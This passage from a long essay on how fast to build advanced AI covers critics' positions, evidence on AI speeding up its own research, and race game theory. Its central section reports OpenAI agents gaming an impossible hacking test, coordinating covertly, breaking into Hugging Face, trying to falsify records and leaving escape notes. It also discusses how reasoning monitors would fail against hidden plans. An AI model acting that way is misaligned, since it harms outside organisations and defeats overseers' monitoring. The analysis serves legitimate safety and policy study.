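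Their other reason is that restrictions tend to fail or to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and open models trail the best closed ones by months. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and then keep tightening the rules. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

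Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That includes paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials in case someone is making a pathogen. These measures help whether or not an attacker used AI. They also require many agencies to work well together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this.

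The comparison with uranium seems hasty, because knowing how to train a frontier model doesn't provide the chips to do it, and only a few factories make those chips. The objection is stronger for copying a capability a few months later, which takes far fewer chips.

They call a policy "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders and Casar bill would act before harm is demonstrated. But it would have to pass Congress like any other bill, and a company that lost control of its own model would be directly responsible for what followed. Their test works better for misuse, because the person directly responsible is usually a customer rather than the company.

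The journalist Derek Thompson also separates AI's economic effects from its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but is much more worried about the risks. In their reply, they concede part of his case, since a criminal who wants to attack a hospital does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably let a company start a frontier training run next year. They favour transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, and they think evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare. These views overlap with the first steps of Amodei's plan. But they object to licensing, so they probably would not give an agency the power to stop the run.

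### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that such a run would lead to AGI at all. In April 2026 he said that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to work on "world models". These learn from video, sound and other data to predict the results of an action. A robot with such a model could compare several actions before choosing one.

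LeCun does not deny that language models are useful, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he says they can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" with signals such as those from industrial sensors. He says this is why nobody has a domestic robot.

On LeCun's view, next year's training run would waste money without bringing human-level AI any closer. But he still wants to build human-level AI, using a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions and plans accordingly. That sounds much like the planner that MIRI fears, so even someone who agrees with him about language models has to ask how people would control it.

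### What the results of 2026 change

By 2026, language models wrote most of the code at AI companies. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found and exploited a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software. These results don't settle LeCun's claim about physical understanding, but they make it less reassuring, because a model can break into a data centre without being able to do simple physical tasks.

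In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money. This comes close to refuting the prediction about persuasion, but doesn't, because giving to charity isn't clearly against one's interests. It also weakens their case for outside limits, because requiring a person's signature offers little protection if the program can persuade that person to sign.

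Other results favour them. Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that researchers have worked on but not yet published. In the first two trials, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists the study under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

The results have little bearing on their main claim, that adoption takes decades. They said in advance that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. That is consistent, but it means nobody can refute the claim for years.

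The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. These agents did their damage during a test. They also got past the locked test environment, which was a limit outside the AI system itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving hundreds of agents hacking tools and a possible route to the internet already counts as deployment. But then a government that wants to regulate deployment would have to oversee what happens inside the laboratory, long before a model's release.

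They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. So the speed of AI research still matters to them, at least as a sign of when to reconsider.

### Present harms

Their argument against early laws on AGI does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage, as a legal scholar observes in Jotwell. Other critics see those harms as the main subject and say that talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid it.

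The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called their 2025 book on the industry *The AI Con*. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres have argued that developers should build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to make safe, instead of one system meant to do everything.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes how talk of superintelligence might serve AI companies. An executive who warns of extinction presents himself as the only person responsible enough to prevent it. Companies can use the prospect of humanity's last invention to excuse losses that investors would not normally tolerate, and to make ordinary regulation look trivial. Even a cautious company has a reason to hurry if a less careful rival might get there first. The money at stake is large. Karpf notes that Anthropic,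 while preparing to go public, boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

O'Sullivan writes that Amazon uses handheld devices in its warehouses to dictate workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse and other violence to train the systems that filter them. In Boxtown, a largely Black neighbourhood of Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company emits formaldehyde and other pollutants. None of these harms depends on AGI, and governments could act on all of them now.

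The harms are real, but a fear can be justified even if companies profit from it, as smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of fire. It is just as easy to speculate about the other side's motives. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

The fear of superintelligence has also served the companies less well since O'Sullivan wrote in December 2025, because Sanders and Casar now invoke it in a bill that could dissolve them. O'Sullivan's complaint about neglect holds up better. In 2026 the European Union postponed AI Act duties for systems that people already encounter, though that doesn't show that concern about superintelligence caused the delay.

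These critics come close to the control-first camp on how to handle frontier training runs. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before deployment, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. His safety requirement would apply after training, so a company could still start the run. Gebru's would be stricter, because a frontier model has no defined task and nobody could test it in the way she wants. A regulator who took her advice literally might never approve one.

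### Who owns AI

Populists object to the concentration of power over AI. Left-wing populists worry that a few owners will collect the wealth while workers lose their jobs, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. According to Gage, Guardrails Alliance raises money from AI workers and from teachers' and professors' unions, and says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic".

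Right-wing populists share the hostility to large technology companies but talk more about families, children and local communities. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for children. Gage's "MAGA Populists" had no political committee in 2026 and mostly appeared as voters who had turned against data centres. Both wings of populism oppose data centres. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Across the country, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

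Some populist remedies would not slow AI. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a data centre and recovers the cost by charging a million households $500 each for lines they may never use. A rule that made the data centre's owner pay instead would solve the households' problem, and the owner would probably pay and continue the project. A ban on companion chatbots for children would also not restrict the training of larger models.

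Public ownership could speed up AI development. Sanders's data-centre bill makes a public share of the industry's wealth one condition for lifting its moratorium. If every citizen received a dividend from AI profits, voters would have a reason to oppose a halt, much as oil revenue gives residents of an oil state a reason to support drilling. Populists could answer that a public owner, unlike shareholders, would at least have to weigh the dividend against other things voters care about.

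Left-wing populists have no single answer about next year's training run. Sanders and Casar would stop it, because it would almost certainly exceed their bill's threshold. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together work to defeat candidates rather than to stop training runs. Hawley, on the right, has proposed with Blumenthal that developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing before deployment, which would probably let the training go ahead. Local votes against data centres would hardly affect a run next year, since companies would use sites they already have. If the votes continued, they could hold back the larger runs planned for later in the decade, which people who want a slowdown for different reasons would welcome.

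### When the owners lose control

People who fear a loss of control reply that if a superintelligence escaped, it would make little difference whether a billionaire or the public had owned it. They also reject the suggestion that warnings about the danger are a sales pitch. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, answers people who called the attack on Hugging Face a marketing stunt. OpenAI's models broke into a partner company, OpenAI did not notice for several days, and the police got involved. Newton doubts that any publicity was worth that. He also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints.

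Critics of the industry answer that "rogue AI" is the wrong description. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. She thinks OpenAI benefits from a story about unstoppable machines because it hides the company's negligence. The security professor Oli Buckley, quoted in Häggström's *Going rogue*, also blames the people who rewarded agents for reaching an objective and relaxed the normal security controls. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doesn't deny that AI systems sometimes attack on their own, but he is "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology".

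The test's design does not seem to have been the whole cause. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, from Cybernetic Forests, reports that OpenAI was testing two models in parallel and that about 95% of the agents involved came from one of them, an unreleased internal model. Unless OpenAI ran far more copies of that model, something about the model itself made the behaviour more likely.

Newton thinks AI companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. That seems right, and Khlaaf's account should make anyone who fears a loss of control more worried. If a leading company neglected even easy safeguards, it is no comfort that Narayanan and Kapoor consider control easy. Khlaaf's diagnosis also supports outside inspection, which pacing advocates want too.

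They still disagree about whether good engineering would be enough for a more capable system. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the agents would have deceived Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers, and whether smarter agents would have covered their tracks. A better-built test environment might have stopped the agents of July 2026, but it would not have stopped a system that could persuade an engineer to let it out.

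## Evidence on control and on self-improvement

People who disagree about how fast to build AGI often disagree about two factual questions: whether today's methods can keep more capable systems under control, and whether AI is speeding up its own development so much that safety work will fall behind. Until recently, arguments about both relied mostly on principle and small experiments. The evidence is now much better, although AI companies supplied most of it and withheld some.

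### The attack on Hugging Face

Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

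The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks are impossible. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave each other messages on an internal server meant for software packages. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

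They seem to have been aiming for a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to deceive the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and secondarily for answers. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method.

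The agents were fairly well organised. One gave out hundreds of assignments. Others, with little time left on their own tasks, ran experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the rest useful information. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although many wrote in their reasoning that it was unauthorised. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop others from copying private data.

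Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A security alert at OpenAI went off on 19 July. By then the agents had spent six days breaking further into OpenAI's own systems and had full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two intrusions the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

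OpenAI could have known much earlier. The first message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the unauthorised internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security staff who repaired it did not understand what the board was and erased it by accident. When the tests resumed, the agents had a new board within hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

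Anthropic, Meta and Google, like OpenAI, disclosed breaches during tests in 2026. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three outside organisations in tests that the company had set up wrongly.

### Poor operations or a limit

OpenAI's account contains plenty of support for the view that poor operations were to blame. The company had deliberately switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do. It later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, and found that the models' tendency to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, was not running on the original test either. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

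Both results are encouraging, but neither shows the problem is solved. A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one agent in ten would break into other systems without the safeguards and one in a thousand with them. Among 20,000 agents, 20 would still break in, and in July a single agent started the message board that about 1,200 used.

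The monitoring result probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI tested them on an incident it already understood. The agents also wrote down what they were doing, which made them easier to monitor. At least a fifth of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in falsifying records of their actions, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials. They did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. Such monitoring would be much less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

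Missing safeguards also don't explain why the agents tried to cheat. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complicated forms of cheating, which training then rewarded, had become more common as the run went on. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained models to work together on shared tasks, and they carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

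This fits a premise of the control-first argument, that developers cannot yet reliably give a system the goals they intend. The case is mild, since the agents' goals were apparently little more than to pass a test and help each other pass. But nobody at OpenAI had chosen those goals, and the company only worked out afterwards what had gone wrong.

Other tests suggest that current models often break rules. In June 2026 METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that made up about 5% of the attackers, than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It cautioned that a test's wording can affect how often models cheat. In a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Ignoring a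 rule in a test is far less serious than attacking a company, but in July rule-breaking in a test led to such an attack.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the September incidents that led OpenAI to pause training supports this view, because an internal model again got unauthorised internet access after the company had tightened its controls.

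To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rerun the same models with the operational faults corrected. If poor operations were to blame, the models should then behave well even in situations nobody had prepared for. If there is a deeper limit, each fix should work only until a more capable model gets around it.

According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators would need to run every model involved in such a study, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. They could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

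Wijk and colleagues could do little of this. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI has quarantined and says its own researchers cannot use. The records were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the attackers, to read them. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading.

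Outside testing also tends to focus on what models can do. In its September pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR examined only the model's effect on AI research and explicitly did not assess its alignment.

The evidence on control supports pacing advocates most. The failures were visible and partly repairable, but the repairs took months, and a company releasing models faster would have had less time to make them. The evidence also supports OpenAI's later proposal that developers demonstrate their safeguards at each threshold, since OpenAI would have failed such a demonstration in July. It gives much less support to Yampolskiy's view that full control is impossible, because the safeguards OpenAI had left off seem to work fairly well on current models.

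The case for slowing down would be weaker if outsiders ran stronger models on impossible tasks for several months, in numbers like those of July, and found no breach. A breach by a model that had hidden its plans from a working monitor would be a strong argument for a halt.

### A doubling at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a single company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied the company's internal data on training, computing power and staff, along with test results for unreleased models. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

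METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

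Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mostly as assistants. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

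The estimate is less solid than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year's growth look faster by comparison.

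Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

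The speedup was hard to see from outside because some models were unreleased. Fist and Khan could point to an independent index that showed no recent speedup as of August. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue there was none, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. He notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models.

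Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, but that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of that research. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In practice AI also speeds up the work that people lead, by an amount the index doesn't measure. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

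METR found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated how much progress had accelerated. METR had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The February report relied partly on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced any researchers.

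In later informal polls, employees reported a much larger gain, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

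Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must nevertheless be working several times as fast. She works at METR, but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument goes like this:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose that each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without extra growth in compute, software has to contribute three. It must therefore improve three times as fast. If software contributed two-thirds of progress at the start, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
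2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. Tripling it without more computing for experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much research work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. To keep up the faster pace for several months, they need still more help, so Cotra's rough guess for today is a tenfold speedup.

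The result depends mostly on the square in the second step, which assumes that research work and experiments matter equally. If research work had a weight of 70% instead of half, tripling software progress would take only about 4.8 times as much work. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain. It is close to the staff's own figure, but that is little confirmation if the staff were guessing.

### Why time horizons no longer settle it

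For several years, the best-known measure of AI progress was METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

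In 2026 the best models exceeded the range that METR could measure reliably. METR warned in May that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few tasks that long. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Cheating caused a second problem. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. Counting them as successes would credit the model with skills it may not have, but counting them as failures might underrate it, since a model that finds a hidden answer may also have been able to solve the task without it.

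On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, whose view of AI as normal technology predicts this kind of gap, told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised.

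The gap matters for self-improvement because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. Epoch AI has found a similar pattern, with faster progress mostly on tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. The most striking result so far is also in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the field's most famous open problems, in a form that software can verify.

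Agents succeed much less consistently at paid work. The SemiAnalysis test gave them up to eight hours for realistic tasks in eleven fields, including finance, biology and chip design. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%. No model completed any legal tasks. Safety filters limited some models in cybersecurity and biology, so the scores somewhat understate what those models can do, but the filters can't explain the failures in law.

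Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues against a rapid takeoff using internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI can finish in real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The gap is widening, which is a problem for forecasts that extend the chart.

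But Naam's data and METR's study can both be right, because Naam looks at what AI can do alone, while Anthropic's researchers mostly work with it. An assistant that could never finish a week-long project alone might still save a researcher four days by writing the code and analysing the results. The figures also come from different companies, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

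### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts differ so much because a small change in how each advance in AI affects the speed of the next has a large effect later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic needs six months for a step that used to take a year. Better models may shorten the next step, while harder problems and a shortage of computing power for experiments may lengthen it. If each step takes q times as long as the one before, ten steps, starting with the six-month one, take 6 × (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q) months.

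| Length of each step compared with the last | Time for ten years' progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Half as long (q = 0.5) | 1 year |
| 10% shorter (q = 0.9) | 3 years and 3 months |
| The same | 5 years |
| 10% longer (q = 1.1) | 8 years |

Nobody knows the value of q. METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of these obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

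Several forecasters had expected less acceleration than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. After the report, many people moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks most of these revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things for months. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

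| Forecaster | What they expect |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Very rapid progress soon, and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months |
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds as a naive extrapolation suggests |
| Mowshowitz | A somewhat less than even chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028 (a target) |
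| Naam | Much slower growth in real-world ability than forecasts of imminent superintelligence assume |
| Narayanan | Decades before the economy fully adapts, even if models improve quickly |

The rows do not all describe the same event, so Narayanan could be right about the economy even if Cotra is right about the laboratories. OpenAI gives a target rather than a prediction, and it has commercial reasons to sound confident. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, and on his forecast a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would take up a good part of the time left.

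Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The published numbers don't quite establish this, since the estimate is 1.9, just under the required 2, and its interval extends down to 1.5. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects and hasn't yet observed.

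The evidence on self-improvement gives considerable support to the employees who asked for tools to slow AI development. Such tools take time to build, and outsiders could not see a doubling until METR looked inside the company, so there is good reason to start early. The need for inside access also makes embedded evaluators look more useful. The evidence supports an immediate halt less strongly, because it comes from one company and mostly from tasks a computer can score. It also supports race advocates, who already argued that self-improvement could widen a small lead.

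McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, but the next few models will provide better evidence than any argument about the last few. If the pace rose from twice to three or four times the old rate, or if METR's staff began to find AI-designed tests useful, the fast forecasts and the case for a halt would be much more credible. The view that there is no emergency would be stronger if the pace were still about double at the end of 2027, or if the gains appeared to come mainly from training models on the kinds of task the index measures.

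## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Even developers who believe the fast forecasts may keep racing if they expect their rivals to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

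### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can raise its score by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

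A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" e is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But its chance of causing a disaster also rises by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, teams are fully safe. Having more teams (n) or more enmity (e) lowers s.

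Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know more. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' capabilities is dangerous here because it helps teams judge when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, since it has little chance of winning safely. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

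There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When capability and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The teams in the model choose their safety level once and cannot make a deal, so the model may not count against studies like METR's, which showed Anthropic's rivals how fast the company was moving. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that friendlier teams could agree on a safer approach or merge.

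### A two-player example

A simpler game, with invented figures, shows when a deal would hold. Suppose two developers value winning at +10, losing at −10, and a disaster that hits both at −100. If neither races, both get 0. If both race and avoid a disaster, each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is also 0. A disaster is 1.5 times as likely with two racers as with one, because the second racer's system could go wrong too.

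| Risk if one races / if both race | Both stop | You race, rival stops | You stop, rival races | Both race | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 3% | 0 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −3 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 10% / 15% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −15 | Do what the rival does |
| 40% / 60% | 0 | −34 | −46 | −60 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma that companies often say they are in. In the second row, the risk is high enough that a developer does better to stop if its rival stops, but it still does better to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In the third row, a developer should stop even if its rival doesn't. With these payoffs, the shift from the first row to the second comes at a risk of about 9%, and the shift from the second to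 the third at about 17%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule for the first change. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to stop can hold once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 10% for a disaster nine times as bad and 1% for one 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a stag hunt. A commenter points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to let him live more or less forever might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

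Each side also acts on its own estimate. If Trump sees the first row because he thinks an AI takeover is a hoax, he will race whatever China does. A Chinese leader who sees the second row will then want to race too. So one government's alarm is not enough for an agreement.

### Stopping alone

According to Axios, the leading developers increasingly agree that they may soon need to slow down but that none can risk doing it alone. Geoffrey Irving rejected this reasoning in August 2026, writing that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory.

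Irving could be right because the danger is now as high as in the third row. But that row assumes that a second racer adds risk. The LessWrong post assumes that only the winner's AI matters, so a second racer adds none. At a 40% risk, racing against a rival would then be worth −40 and stopping −46, and stopping alone would be best only if disaster was certain. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this assumption for smaller disasters, because it came from one company's test and would not have happened if that company had stopped, regardless of who was ahead. For an AI takeover, the most capable system probably matters most, so a laboratory that is behind would reduce the risk less by stopping than the leader would.

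He could also be right if others would follow, as he expects. In the second row, a developer that stops first gets −19 if its rival carries on and 0 if its rival stops too, compared with −15 if both keep racing. Stopping first is therefore better if the rival has more than a 21% chance of following (1 − 15/19). That doesn't seem an absurd hope among companies whose chief executives have said they would pause together. The hope is weaker when several rivals must all follow, or when one of them is in another country.

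So Irving's claim is plausible for someone who already thinks the risk is high, but he has not shown that the risk is high. The companies' claim is also too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed work since July without any agreement, so they can evidently withstand a delay of weeks, though nobody has tested whether either could withstand a year.

### Watching a rival stop

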